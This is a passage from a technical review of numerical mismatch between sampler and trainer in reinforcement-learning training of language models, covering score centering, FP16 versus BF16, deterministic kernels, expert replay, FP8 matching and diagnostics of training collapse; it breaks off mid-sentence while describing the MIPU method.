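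For an outlier token with $q=0.99$ and $p=0.01$, the derivative is 0.99 without correction and 0.01 with centering. Yao and colleagues obtained the same 0.01 by multiplying by the mismatch ratio. In the opposite case, with $q=0.001$ and $p=0.9$, suppose that only this token earns a reward. The correct expected update is 0.090, but centering gives 0.001. Like IcePop, centering removes the drift at such a prefix, but the model learns almost nothing there.

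Marek and Ryabinin point out that a critic that output the exact expected reward at each prefix would also cancel the drift. Centering gives the same expected update without a critic. The baseline still affects the variance of the centered estimate, which Han and Hu show grows without limit as a constant baseline moves away from its best value. That value differs from prompt to prompt, so it makes sense to keep subtracting the group mean.

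Because the correction is a subtraction, it also works on top of a capped or masked weight $w_v$. The trainer then subtracts the average of the weighted scores, and the update for a sampled token $y_t$ is

$$R\,\Big(w_{y_t}s_{y_t}-\sum_v q_v w_v s_v\Big).$$

Centering removes any drift that capping or masking the weights brings back. It changes nothing when the weights are exact, because the sum is already zero.

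### The top-128 approximation

The average score requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary. For Qwen3's 152,000 tokens that is about 608 kilobytes per position, or 20 terabytes for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin record only the sampler's 128 most probable tokens, the set $H$, and fill in the rest with the trainer's probabilities, rescaled by

$$\kappa=\frac{1-q(H)}{1-p(H)}$$

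so that the total is 1. Here $q(H)$ and $p(H)$ are the total probabilities that the sampler and the trainer give to the recorded tokens. Since $\sum_v p_v s_v=0$ over the whole vocabulary, the sum over the missing tokens equals minus the sum over the recorded ones, and the average score reduces to

$$\bar s\approx\sum_{v\in H}(q_v-\kappa\,p_v)\,s_v.$$

The trainer can obtain this from an ordinary loss, $-R\,\big(\log p_{y_t}-\sum_{v\in H}c_v\log p_v\big)$, by treating $c_v=q_v-\kappa p_v$ as a constant. On matched hardware, run times were within 1 per cent of those of the other methods. Those runs used a custom sampler, and the overhead of returning 128 probabilities per token may differ in vLLM or SGLang.

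In Marek and Ryabinin's runs, the 128 tokens accounted for over 99.9 per cent of the sampler's probability on average in all settings but the harshest, where they accounted for 99.45 per cent. Training with 128 tokens, or even 32, worked as well as training with the full vocabulary.

In a later comparison with a conflicting result, Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026, *Regularized Score Centering*) estimated the average score by drawing extra tokens from the sampler at each prefix. This estimate is unbiased and requires no additional responses. Every version of it gave a higher final test score than the top-128 approximation, on Countdown and on mathematics with Qwen3-32B, though the mathematics results come from one run per setting. The reason for the disagreement is unclear. The trainer in *Regularized Score Centering* took 64 or 65 updates between refreshes, which should make its probabilities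 a poorer model of the sampler's tail, but Marek and Ryabinin also tested a 64-step interval.

### Experiments with severe mismatch

Marek and Ryabinin applied each correction to the same objective, a plain policy gradient with group-centered rewards and one update per batch. They kept the default limits from the original papers or from verl. Using the same objective isolates the correction rules, but it also means that IcePop, for example, ran without its usual PPO clip.

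The most controlled test trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown with three seeds, adding a fixed random offset to the sampler's weights at three sizes. DPPO collapsed at about steps 160, 80 and 20, from the smallest offset to the largest. TIS stayed stable at the smallest offset and collapsed near steps 180 and 40 at the larger two. At the largest offset, only the runs with score centering were stable, whether it was used alone or combined with TIS or masking. Because the offset never changes, these conditions are close to ideal for producing the feedback loop, and so for showing the benefit of a method that removes it.

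Quantisation is a more realistic source of mismatch. With an 8-bit integer sampler for the same model, centering was again best, alone or combined, while PPO and DAPO collapsed. The larger experiments trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics:

- With an FP8 sampler, even the uncorrected policy gradient was stable for 800 steps and reached 58 per cent.
- With a 4-bit floating-point attention cache, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps and masking failed late in training. Centering reached 52 per cent and TIS 51.
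- With an 8-bit integer sampler and a 4-bit integer cache, centering reached 30 per cent, TIS 12, and every other method less than 5.

The second result is a tie. The third is a large difference, based on four seeds for centering and three for TIS, but most other methods had only one run. All these figures measure the accuracy of responses sampled during training, so they include any damage quantisation does to the sampler, and the 16-bit model might score higher.

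Li, Zhou and Lan obtained a similar result with an FP8 sampler for Qwen3-0.6B. After 40 steps, centering and on-policy training both reached 46.5 per cent test accuracy, compared with 43.2 for TIS and 26.4 without correction. The models trained with TIS and centering diverged equally little from an on-policy model, about as much as a second on-policy run did. FP8 sampling made no visible difference to the 30-billion-parameter model but seriously harmed this small one within 40 steps, although the tasks also differed.

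When Marek and Ryabinin refreshed the sampler only every 64 steps, centering combined with TIS or masking did best, and centering alone did worse. They attribute this to the covariance, which centering still measures under the old sampler. They recommend the combination whenever the trainer can move far between refreshes.

They also conclude that drift causes the instability, since removing it was enough to stabilise training under severe quantisation. The evidence only partly supports this, because centering changes more than the average update. It also shrinks the individual gradient for the outlier with $q=0.99$ and $p=0.01$ by a factor of 99, and that alone could prevent some collapses. A run with an accurate critic would help separate the two explanations, because a critic removes the drift without shrinking the outlier's score.

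### Longer responses and agent tasks

The original experiments limited responses to 512 or 1,024 tokens. Bai and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens in mathematics runs with Qwen3-8B-Base, using an FP8 sampler that they refreshed every 64 updates. The runs with centering kept learning throughout, with or without TIS, which is good evidence that centering does not depend on short responses.

It did much worse on tasks in which the model acts in an environment over many turns. Their remedy adds a penalty, at each prefix, on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trainer to the sampler. In the survival game Crafter, the average final score over three seeds was 1.1 for centering, 3.3 for centering with TIS, and 14.2 with the penalty as well. They also trained a 35-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs in a fully asynchronous system. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the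 benchmark SWE-bench Verified, from one run each:

| Learning rate | TIS | Centering | Centering + TIS | Centering + TIS + penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 52.3 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 54.8 |
| 0.000002 | 51.5 | 21.1 | 36.0 | 54.5 |

At the lower rate, centering helped and the penalty did not. At the higher rate, adding centering to TIS lowered the result by 15 points, and adding the penalty more than made up the loss. Single runs can mislead, but a gap that large is reason not to assume that centering is harmless to add to TIS when the sampler is stale. Both engines used 16-bit numbers here, so the mismatch came mostly from staleness.

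The penalty pulls the trainer towards the sampler whatever the rewards are, as the drift does when the mean reward is positive. With a quantised sampler and frequent refreshes, the penalty could therefore start its own feedback loop. At the strength used for Crafter (0.01), the pull in the two-token example is about 0.001 per update, a hundredth of the drift under a constant reward of 1, so any such loop would be slow.

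One other team has adopted centering. *s$^3$* (2026), which trains groups of cooperating models, adds it to IcePop for a model with an FP8 sampler and a lag of up to four updates. The team turns centering off for a smaller model sampled in 16-bit precision.

### Whether mild mismatch only delays collapse

Marek and Ryabinin chose severe mismatch because, with milder settings, the best methods were indistinguishable in the runs their budget allowed. They treat short runs with a large mismatch as a proxy for long runs with a small one, reasoning that drift accumulates, so mild mismatch should also destabilise training, but later. If they are right, Qiu and colleagues' finding that FP8 sampling was stable with token weights does not conflict with the results of a team at Microsoft, whose runs diverged even with a 16-bit sampler.

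The noise experiment gives the claim limited support, since every method that collapsed did so earlier when the noise was larger. But TIS did not collapse at the smallest noise, and it is unclear whether it would have collapsed with longer training.

The two-token example suggests that both can happen. Let the first token earn 1 and the second $1-g$, and let the sampler's log-odds for the first token always be lower than the trainer's by $b$. The expected uncorrected update to the trainer's log-odds is then

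$$p\,(1-q)\,\big(g-(1-e^{-b})\big).$$

For $b=0.405$, the term $1-e^{-b}$ is one third. If the first token's reward is higher by more than a third, the signal is stronger than the drift at every step, and training ends up preferring that token however long it runs. If the difference is smaller, the drift outweighs the signal. When the choice of token has no effect on the reward ($g=0$), this happens at any offset, though more slowly when the offset is small.

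Most tokens in a long response probably have little effect on the reward, so the prediction of a delayed collapse is plausible for uncorrected training. It is less plausible for TIS, which has no drift at a prefix where every ratio is below the cap. When the mismatch is mild, nearly every prefix meets this condition, and the remaining drift comes from occasional ratios above the cap.

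## The case for removing the numerical mismatch

Importance weights, masks and centering correct the gradient but leave the sampler and the trainer computing different probabilities. The alternative is to make the two engines compute the same probabilities. If $p=q$ whenever the model weights are identical, every mismatch ratio is 1, so there is no numerical drift to subtract or numerical outlier to cap.

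Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that importance weights solve only part of the problem. The weights correct the gradient for the trainer's probabilities, but users receive responses from an inference engine, whose probabilities differ. Suppose the trainer gives right answers a total probability of 0.6 and the inference engine gives them 0.5. Exact weighting raises the first figure, but the second may not rise with it. Qi and colleagues call this the *deployment gap*. Their measurements suggest that it starts out small. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.9 per cent on AIME 2024 when it generated answers in BF16, 30.9 in FP16 and 28.4 with 32-bit numbers. The gap could still widen if the mismatch grows during training.

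### FP16 instead of BF16

BF16 and FP16 both store a number in 16 bits but divide the bits differently. BF16 uses 8 bits for the exponent, which sets the range, and 7 for the *mantissa*, which sets how finely the format can distinguish nearby values. FP16 uses 5 bits for the exponent and 10 for the mantissa. The next number that can be represented after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16, so FP16 is eight times as fine.

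Adding 0.003 to 1 twice shows why this matters for two engines that add in different orders:

| Order of addition | BF16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| $(1+0.003)+0.003$ | 1 | 1.0059 |
| $1+(0.003+0.003)$ | 1.0078 | 1.0059 |

In BF16, adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1, because 1.003 rounds down. Adding 0.003 twice, one term at a time, therefore still gives 1, but adding the two small terms together first gives 1.006, which rounds up. Real kernels usually add in 32 bits and round only the result to 16, so most disagreements start out smaller than this one. FP16 makes each disagreement smaller but doesn't remove them all.

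Qi and colleagues measured a mismatch about 24 times smaller over whole responses with FP16. Such a reduction has a large effect on the product of the token ratios. For example, if every token's log-ratio shrinks by a factor of 8, $\chi^2$ shrinks by a factor of 64. In the earlier example with $\chi^2=0.001$ and 4,096 tokens, this raises the effective sample size from about 2 per cent of the batch to 94 per cent, and the exact weight for a whole response becomes usable.

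Qi and colleagues devised the test that DPPO's developers later used, which has 1,460 solvable mathematics problems. With BF16 in both engines, plain GRPO peaked at 73 per cent accuracy in verl and 84 per cent in another library, Oat, and then collapsed. Token-level TIS delayed the collapse and raised the peaks to 82 and 88 per cent. GSPO stayed stable longer than token-level TIS, although it doesn't use the sampler's probabilities. Response-level MIS was the only correction added to GRPO that prevented collapse, but accuracy rose slowly and reached at most 95 per cent.

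With FP16 in both engines, a policy gradient with the plain, uncapped importance ratio outperformed every BF16 method. It reached 99 per cent accuracy on the training problems and 39 per cent on AIME 2024, where response-level MIS in BF16 reached 34 per cent. The choice of algorithm made little difference in FP16. Qi and colleagues attribute the lower peak accuracy of response-level MIS to the deployment gap, but noisy importance weights that slow learning could explain it equally well. Testing the same trained model in both engines would distinguish the two explanations.

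Another of their experiments kept the trainer in BF16 and changed only the sampler's precision. Training stayed stable for longer as the sampler became more precise, and it did not collapse with a 32-bit sampler. Because the trainer's format never changed, this is good evidence that the mismatch between sampler and trainer caused the instability, rather than the coarseness of the trainer's gradients. However, the 32-bit sampler was nearly three times slower, whereas switching to FP16 does not reduce speed.

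FP16 also helped on other models. A 3-billion-parameter model derived from Llama became unstable after about 150 steps in BF16 but trained smoothly in FP16. A run that trained only small added matrices (LoRA) collapsed after about 600 steps in BF16 but did not collapse in FP16. On the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, FP16 improved stability and accuracy with all three algorithms the team tried.

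The drawback of FP16 is its narrow range. Its largest number is about 65,500, while BF16 goes up to about $3\times10^{38}$. Small gradients can also round to zero, which trainers prevent by multiplying the loss by a large factor and dividing the gradients by it afterwards. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that very large models may overflow the format. They also saw occasional spikes in the mismatch with FP16 in verl, so some mismatch remains. How much FP16 helps evidently depends on the setting. In Yu and colleagues' short runs on grade-school problems, it scored within 0.3 points of uncorrected training on all three models.

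### A fixed order of addition

FP16 makes the rounding errors smaller. A more thorough remedy is to make both engines round in exactly the same way, which requires them to add the same numbers in the same order.

A first step is to use *batch-invariant* kernels, which always split up a request's sums in the same way. Ordinary kernels split them differently as the load on the server changes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version in which attention over 6,000 tokens always uses pieces of 2,048, 2,048 and 1,904 tokens. The scheduler must also keep these pieces whole. If it can process 8,192 tokens at once and two 6,000-token prompts arrive, it would normally take all of the first and 2,192 tokens of the second, which cuts the second prompt's middle piece after 144 tokens. LMSYS changed it to cut only between pieces.

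This makes the sampler agree with itself, but not necessarily with the trainer. One remaining difference is the number of chips. Samplers often use *tensor parallelism*, which splits each layer's weights across several chips, while an FSDP trainer computes each layer's sums on one chip. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, trace the problem to layers in which each chip computes part of a sum. With eight terms, one chip adds them in a row, but two chips compute $(a_1+\dots+a_4)+(a_5+\dots+a_8)$. Their kernels always add in pairs:

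$$\big((a_1+a_2)+(a_3+a_4)\big)+\big((a_5+a_6)+(a_7+a_8)\big).$$

Two chips can each compute half of this expression, or four chips one pair each, without changing the order of the additions. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 problems under twelve combinations of batch size and number of chips. The model gave an average of 12 different responses per problem with ordinary kernels, 7.87 with batch-invariant kernels, and 1 with the pairwise kernels.

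The divergence between sampler and trainer was exactly zero when vLLM and FSDP used the same kernels. In that setup, Qwen3-1.7B reached an accuracy of 0.73 on GSM8K, compared with 0.68 for batch-invariant kernels alone and 0.60 for ordinary ones. This gain is surprisingly large, because Yao and colleagues had found the mismatch negligible on the same benchmark with a much larger dense model. Results from one small model on easy problems are weak evidence for the size of the effect.

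A fixed order slows computation because, as *QaRL* (2026) explains, it limits how freely a graphics chip can schedule its parallel work. LMSYS reports a slowdown of 61.5 per cent for Thinking Machines' original kernels and an average of 34 per cent for its own. If sampling takes 70 per cent of training time, a sampler that needs 34 per cent more time lengthens training by about 24 per cent. Zhang and colleagues' kernels increased Qwen3-8B's response time on four chips by 22 to 63 per cent. Applying a token weight adds far less time, and LMSYS recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging.

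Newer systems have reduced this slowdown substantially. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Detent* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. The batch affects the result because the engine uses it to choose a kernel. The engines' deterministic modes avoid this choice by keeping one conservative kernel for each operation, but on two large models they take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. *Detent* instead fixes the few values that determine the choice, and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. These values need tuning for the expected traffic, because values tuned for a different kind of workload can make the engine more than four times slower.

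When the trainer used the same kernels and values as the sampler, it reproduced every log-probability bit for bit. Sampling took 3 per cent longer per token, and a whole training step took up to 18 per cent longer. When Xin and colleagues then repeated Qi and colleagues' BF16 recipe, GRPO collapsed with the standard engine but stayed stable with the matched one. So BF16 was not harmful as long as both engines rounded the same way.

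DeepSeek also applies exact matching to very large models, using bitwise batch-invariant kernels in pre-training, post-training and inference. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the kernels' overhead as minimal. Researchers can also use an engine without mismatch as an experimental control, as *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* does.

### Replaying the sampler's experts

Mismatch is easier to reduce in mixture-of-experts models, because much of their extra mismatch comes from one kind of decision, the choice of which experts to use. Suppose a layer uses the two experts with the highest scores. The sampler computes scores of 2, 1.001 and 1.000 for three experts, and the trainer computes 2, 1.000 and 1.001. The sampler then uses the first and second experts, while the trainer uses the first and third. If the layer weights the chosen experts by a softmax of their scores, a difference of 0.001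 changes which expert receives about 27 per cent of the weight.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, record which experts the sampler used for each token and make the trainer use the same ones. If $m_i$ is 1 for the experts that the sampler selected and 0 for the others, and $z_i$ is the trainer's own score, expert $i$ gets the share

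$$g_i=\frac{m_i\,e^{z_i}}{\sum_j m_j\,e^{z_j}}.$$

The selection comes from the sampler, but the shares depend on the trainer's scores, so the trainer can still adjust them. GSPO's developers had used a different kind of replay, which copies the selection from the trainer's own earlier pass and so corrects for changes between updates but not for differences between the engines.

Ma and colleagues compared SGLang with Megatron on about 20 million tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B. The two engines selected at least one different expert for 94 per cent of tokens. Replay halved the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 measured for a dense 8-billion-parameter model. It also made tokens with large probability ratios a tenth as common. Some mismatch remained, as one would expect, because replay doesn't change how either engine adds numbers.

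The training runs used mathematics problems, responses of up to 30,720 tokens and one update per batch, for at most 180 steps. The table gives the best average score that each run reached on four benchmarks:

| Method | Fine-tuned model | Collapse | Base model | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.2 | step 60 | 61.7 | step 105 |
| GRPO + TIS | 66.2 | step 105 | 69.2 | none |
| GRPO + replay | 71.8 | none | 70.7 | none |
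| GRPO + TIS + replay | 70.1 | none | 69.2 | none |

Replay beat TIS on both models, and adding TIS to replay did not help. On a multi-turn software-engineering task, GRPO collapsed after about 90 steps and solved 31.8 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, while GRPO with replay stayed stable and solved 38.6 per cent. Replay reduced training throughput by only about 3 per cent.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues found the reverse on a model of the same size and type. Capped token weights prevented the collapse, but replay alone did not. Their sampler used 8-bit numbers and their trainer used 16-bit numbers. This probably explains the difference, since replay cannot remove a gap in precision but token weights can at least partly correct for it.

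Replay also has a drawback that a throughput test does not measure. The trainer computes the probability that the model would assign if it used the sampler's experts, but as the weights change, the trainer's own scores may select different ones. The next version of the sampler will use these new scores to choose its experts.

### The same low precision on both sides

Teams that want the speed of 8-bit sampling can remove much of the mismatch by training in 8 bits too. *Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) keeps a 16-bit master copy of the weights but rounds weights and activations to FP8 in the trainer's forward pass exactly as the sampler does. Matching the sampler requires the same block sizes as well as the same format, because all numbers in a block share one scaling factor. The gradients that pass between layers stay in BF16.

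They compared this scheme with BF16 in both engines and with the common mixture of a BF16 trainer and an FP8 sampler. The scores are averages over three or four mathematics and science benchmarks:

| Model and training data | Longest response | BF16 in both | BF16 trainer, FP8 sampler | FP8 in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, GSM8K and MATH | 8K | 23.2 | 13.0 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K and MATH | 8K | 56.9 | did not converge | 55.9 |
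| Qwen3-8B-Base, GSM8K and MATH | 8K | 63.8 | 60.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K and MATH | 16K | 58.7 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, GSM8K and MATH | 16K | 64.0 | did not converge | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DeepMATH | 16K | 54.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 |

Using FP8 in both engines beat the mixture every time. Xi and colleagues say that it usually loses less than 1 per cent against BF16, but their own scores show losses of about 3 points in two of the six settings. A training step for an 8-billion-parameter model ran 1.16 times as fast as with BF16.

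None of these runs used importance weights, so they show that matching works better than no correction, but not that it works better than TIS. With TIS, training with Qiu and colleagues' FP8 sampler did about as well as 16-bit training on Qwen3-8B-Base, one of the same models. Their mixture-of-experts experiment is stronger evidence for matching, because the mixed run failed despite TIS and the run that used FP8 for both sampling and training did not.

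### Stale weights and Microsoft's experience

Matching the engines sets the mismatch ratio to 1 but does not reduce staleness, so the update ratio is unchanged. Li and colleagues warn that a correction that stabilises training under one source of mismatch can fail under the other. An exact match does make staleness easier to handle, because the $q$ that the sampler recorded is then also $p_{\text{old}}$. An asynchronous system therefore no longer needs an extra pass through weights that it has already overwritten, and recomputation, bypass and the decoupled form become the same calculation.

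Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes these issues in training a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters active per token. Small numerical discrepancies sometimes accumulated until a run diverged. Restarting from a checkpoint before the collapse often failed because some of the damage to the weights had occurred many steps earlier. The team instead went back to a model from before reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it on about a million reasoning traces from the failed run, and continued from there.

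Microsoft AI dates these failures to early development, before it had introduced its stability measures, so they don't show that runs diverge even when the engines are closely matched. The measures were BF16 in both engines, replay of the sampler's experts, and replay of the restricted set of tokens from *top-p* sampling. Without the last of these, runs could diverge within a few steps. Restarts after a collapse became less frequent once the measures were in place. This supports reducing the mismatch, but the team also improved its algorithm over the same period, which may account for some of the added stability.

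Microsoft AI still kept several safeguards that have little to do with rounding. The trainer took five gradient steps between sampler updates and discarded any response more than eight sampler updates (40 gradient steps) old. It also capped the ratio between the current and the sampling policy at 50, because tokens that PPO's clip does not affect had caused gradient spikes. Responses became staler as they grew longer, and the team lowered the learning rate to compensate.

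The learning rate may also affect the numerical mismatch. *Beyond Precision* argues that the mismatch is an optimisation failure that develops along with gradient noise, rather than a fixed property of the two engines. Its remedy is to lower the learning rate when the average response length surges, which it identifies as an early warning of instability. This kept the mismatch down without changing the engines, and gave better peak performance than importance sampling at a constant learning rate. Qi and colleagues also saw the mismatch grow before each collapse. Rounding may therefore start the mismatch, while the updates determine how large it becomes. If so, even a small residual gap, such as the one FP16 leaves, could grow in a long enough run.

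## Whether numerical mismatch alone causes collapse, and whether corrections undo it

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* tests whether rounding differences can start a collapse by training the same model twice and changing only the sampler's arithmetic. One run uses VeXact, a sampler that reproduces an FSDP trainer's log-probabilities bit for bit. VeXact uses the same model code and batch-invariant kernels as the trainer. The comparison run uses vLLM as the sampler and keeps the algorithm, data and settings the same.

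### Training with an exact sampler

The first runs used REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, with one update per batch. This kept staleness and PPO's clip out of the comparison. The larger experiment trained the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems, with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. With vLLM, the model improved at first and then declined after step 280:

| Sampler | Training reward | Validation reward (AIME 2024) |
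|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The dense model Qwen3-1.7B was also much less stable with vLLM than with VeXact. This is good evidence that numerical mismatch alone can ruin a run, because nothing else differed and the sampler always used the current weights.

Mismatch doesn't always ruin a run. Marek and Ryabinin trained a model of the same size with an FP8 sampler and no correction, and training stayed stable for 800 steps. The model's responses were at most 1,024 tokens long, which may explain the difference.

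In *IsoExec*, Jiang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 50 steps, once with ordinary vLLM and Megatron and once with versions that matched almost exactly because they shared a fixed order of arithmetic. Matching did not meaningfully improve the reward, and each step took 25 per cent longer. The ordinary engines had an extra source of mismatch in this model, because the trainer computes some of its attention layers in parallel chunks and the sampler computes them one token at a time. In Jiang's comparison, the two methods' outputs for such a layer differed by up to 0.25. But 50 steps are too few to settle the question, since the vLLM run with Qwen3-30B-A3B was still stable at step 50.

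Collapse can also come much sooner. *Frontier lab training infrastructure as a service*, from Fireworks AI, describes a GLM model whose reward on a number puzzle fell from about 0.9 to under 0.2 around step 20. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between trainer and sampler was about 0.013, nearly nine times what Ma and colleagues measured on Qwen3-30B-A3B. According to Jiang, a run with bitwise-matched engines remained stable. Fireworks AI sells the matched engines, so independent confirmation would be useful. The failed run also discarded about 45 per cent of its tokens through importance sampling and clipping, which may itself have contributed to the collapse.

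### Why recomputation failed unnoticed

The next VeXact experiments used GRPO with four updates per batch. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on the solvable mathematics problems that Qi and colleagues had put together for their FP16 experiments. With the exact sampler, the training reward held near 0.93. With vLLM, both common choices of denominator failed:

- **Recomputation**, which divides by the trainer's old probability $p_{\text{old}}$, fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 during the first 650 steps. It partly recovered, dropped again after about step 1,610, and was near zero after step 1,665.
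- **Bypass**, which divides by the sampler's probability $q$, declined once, to about 0.4, and did not reach zero.

VeXact also remained stable with two other random seeds, with a Llama model of about a billion parameters, and on a different set of mathematics problems.

Recomputation fails because it omits the mismatch ratio $p_{\text{old}}/q$ from every weight. To see the effect on the loss, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* computes

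$$C(r)=-(r-1)\,A$$

for each unclipped token, where $A$ is the advantage and $r$ the ratio. This has the same gradient as PPO's usual term, $-rA$, but is zero when the ratio is 1. With $q$ in the denominator, the average stayed near zero. With $p_{\text{old}}$, it shifted by different amounts for positive and negative advantages, and the larger upward shift was on tokens with negative advantage. The error therefore depends on whether the update rewards or penalises a token, so it can push training in a consistent direction instead of averaging out.

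Part of this contrast is arithmetic, because $p_\theta/q$ averages exactly 1 over all the tokens that the sampler draws, whereas $p_\theta/p_{\text{old}}$ need not. The skew confirms that $p_{\text{old}}$ is the wrong denominator for these data, but it doesn't show how much of the collapse it caused.

The usual monitors missed the start of the decline. Many systems track the KL divergence between the old and new policies with one of two estimates per token:

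$$K_1=-\log r,\qquad K_3=r-1-\log r.$$

Under recomputation, both stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. They stayed flat because $r=p_\theta/p_{\text{old}}$ compares the trainer only with itself. For the earlier token, with $q=0.20$, $p_{\text{old}}=0.30$ and $p_\theta=0.33$, recomputation gives a ratio of 1.10 and a $K_3$ of 0.005, while bypass gives 1.65 and 0.15. $K_1$ has the further weakness that its positive and negative values cancel across a batch.

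Under bypass, both estimates rose noticeably. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* concludes that overall divergence is not enough to reveal the earliest stage of failure. That seems too broad, because the flat curves came from a ratio that leaves out the sampler. Teams that recompute probabilities should at least track $p_{\text{old}}/q$ as well.

### Why bypass failed too

Bypass fails even though it divides by the correct probability. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* attributes the failure to the gradient, which the trainer still computes with its own arithmetic. An update can therefore raise a token's probability in the trainer without raising it in the sampler, which generates the next batch.

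To test this, the study recomputed the log-probabilities of past responses after each update during the first ten steps of training on GSM8K's grade-school problems. With vLLM, 17.3 per cent of the tokens changed in the wrong direction, compared with none with VeXact. These tokens became less probable despite a positive advantage or more probable despite a negative one.

The zero for VeXact cannot cover every token. If a right answer and a wrong answer to the same problem both begin with "To", that token has a positive advantage in one and a negative advantage in the other. Its probability given that problem can move in only one direction, so one of the two must count as wrong unless the calculation leaves such cases out. The 17.3 per cent figure also counts tiny and large changes equally. A single update changes most probabilities very little, so a small rounding difference can reverse the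 sign of the change. The result supports the claim that some updates get lost between the engines, but it is a poor measure of how much learning is lost.

PPO's clip may explain at least part of the failure, because under bypass it acts on the mismatch as well as on the update. In *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the bypass form on Qwen3-4B with an FP8 sampler. The bypass form clipped far more tokens than the decoupled forms, which clip only the update ratio. It reduced the measured divergence between the engines, but the model's scores stopped rising. The decoupled form without a cap learned better but had spikes in its gradient norm, and a cap of 2 gave the best balance. All three forms computed gradients in the same trainer, so their different results must come from the weights and the clip.

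### Corrections compared with the exact engine

An exact engine also provides a standard for judging corrections. Without one, a team can see that a correction raised the reward, but not how much the remaining mismatch still costs. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* compared four corrections on Qwen3-1.7B, all of which reject whole responses:

| Ratio used for rejection | Score | Cap on token weights | Ratio that PPO clips | Result |
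|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_\theta/q$ | $K_3$ | none | $p_\theta/q$ | lower reward |
| $p_{\text{old}}/q$ | $K_3$ | none | $p_\theta/q$ | higher reward |
| $p_{\text{old}}/q$ | $K_3$ | 2 | $p_\theta/p_{\text{old}}$ | close to VeXact |
| $p_{\text{old}}/q$ | $K_1$ | 2 | $p_\theta/p_{\text{old}}$ | close to VeXact |

Rejecting responses by the mismatch ratio worked better than using the full ratio between the current trainer and the sampler. The full ratio also includes the change from learning, which PPO's clip already limits, so a response can be rejected because the model has learned from it, even if the two engines assign it similar probabilities under the same weights. With the mismatch ratio, a response is rejected only if the trainer's probability for it already differed greatly from the sampler's before the update.

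Adding a cap on token weights to rejection brought training closest to the exact engine. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* explains this by arguing that mismatch does harm at two scales. A single outlier can distort the gradient in an otherwise fine response, and many small gaps can make a whole response unreliable. This is plausible, but the capped runs also differed in the ratio that PPO clips, so separating the clip from the mismatch may have contributed as much to the improvement as the cap did. No run used capped weights alone, so the comparison doesn't show whether rejection was necessary.

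The choice between $K_1$ and $K_3$ made little difference, although they reject different responses. $K_3$ is never negative, so disagreement in either direction raises a response's score. The $K_1$ score is high only when the trainer assigns a response a lower probability than the sampler did. Responses with large ratios therefore pass under $K_1$, and the cap then limits their token weights. Also rejecting those responses, as $K_3$ does, evidently added little.

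The runs used a rejection threshold of 0.001, which the published formula applies to the sum of the scores over a response. Taken literally, this would reject nearly every long response, because a single token with a gap of 0.05 nats has a $K_3$ of 0.0013. Trust Region Masking instead uses 0.001 as a limit on the average, and these runs presumably did the same. Anyone copying the rule should check whether the code uses the sum or the average, since the two differ by a factor of thousands for long responses.

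These results show that corrections can undo most of the damage in one setting: a small dense model, 16-bit engines and mathematics problems with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. The study tested no corrections on the 30-billion-parameter model, where the mismatch is harder to control. In NVIDIA's experiments, training a similar model with an FP8 sampler failed despite TIS.

The thresholds are also hard to transfer. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* calls such settings largely ad hoc without an exact engine for reference. A team with an exact engine can train with it directly, unless it is too slow for full-scale runs. In that case, the team could set thresholds in small runs with the exact engine and apply them to large runs with an ordinary one. This assumes that the best thresholds stay the same as the model gets larger and its responses get longer, which is doubtful given how much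 the mismatch varies between models.

### Judging updates by the sampler

Liang and colleagues build a training method around what Qi and colleagues called the deployment gap: a better trainer does not guarantee a better sampler. Let $J$ be the average reward of a policy, and let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the trainer and the sampler after $k$ updates. The sampler's improvement is then

$$J(q_{k+1})-J(q_k)=\underbrace{J(q_{k+1})-J(p_{k+1})}_{\text{gap after the update}}+\underbrace{J(p_{k+1})-J(p_k)}_{\text{trainer's improvement}}+\underbrace{J(p_k)-J(q_k)}_{\text{gap before the update}}.$$

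Suppose the trainer improves from 0.52 to 0.55 while the sampler falls from 0.50 to 0.49. The three terms are $-0.06$, $0.03$ and $0.02$, which sum to $-0.01$, the sampler's decline. Ordinary training would keep this update.

Their method, *monotonic inference policy update* (MIPU), has two steps. The first addresses the last two terms together, $J(p_{k+1})-J(q_k)$, by training with TIS and a cap of 2. The second copies the new weights to the sampler, generates responses to a validation batch, and estimates the remaining gap as

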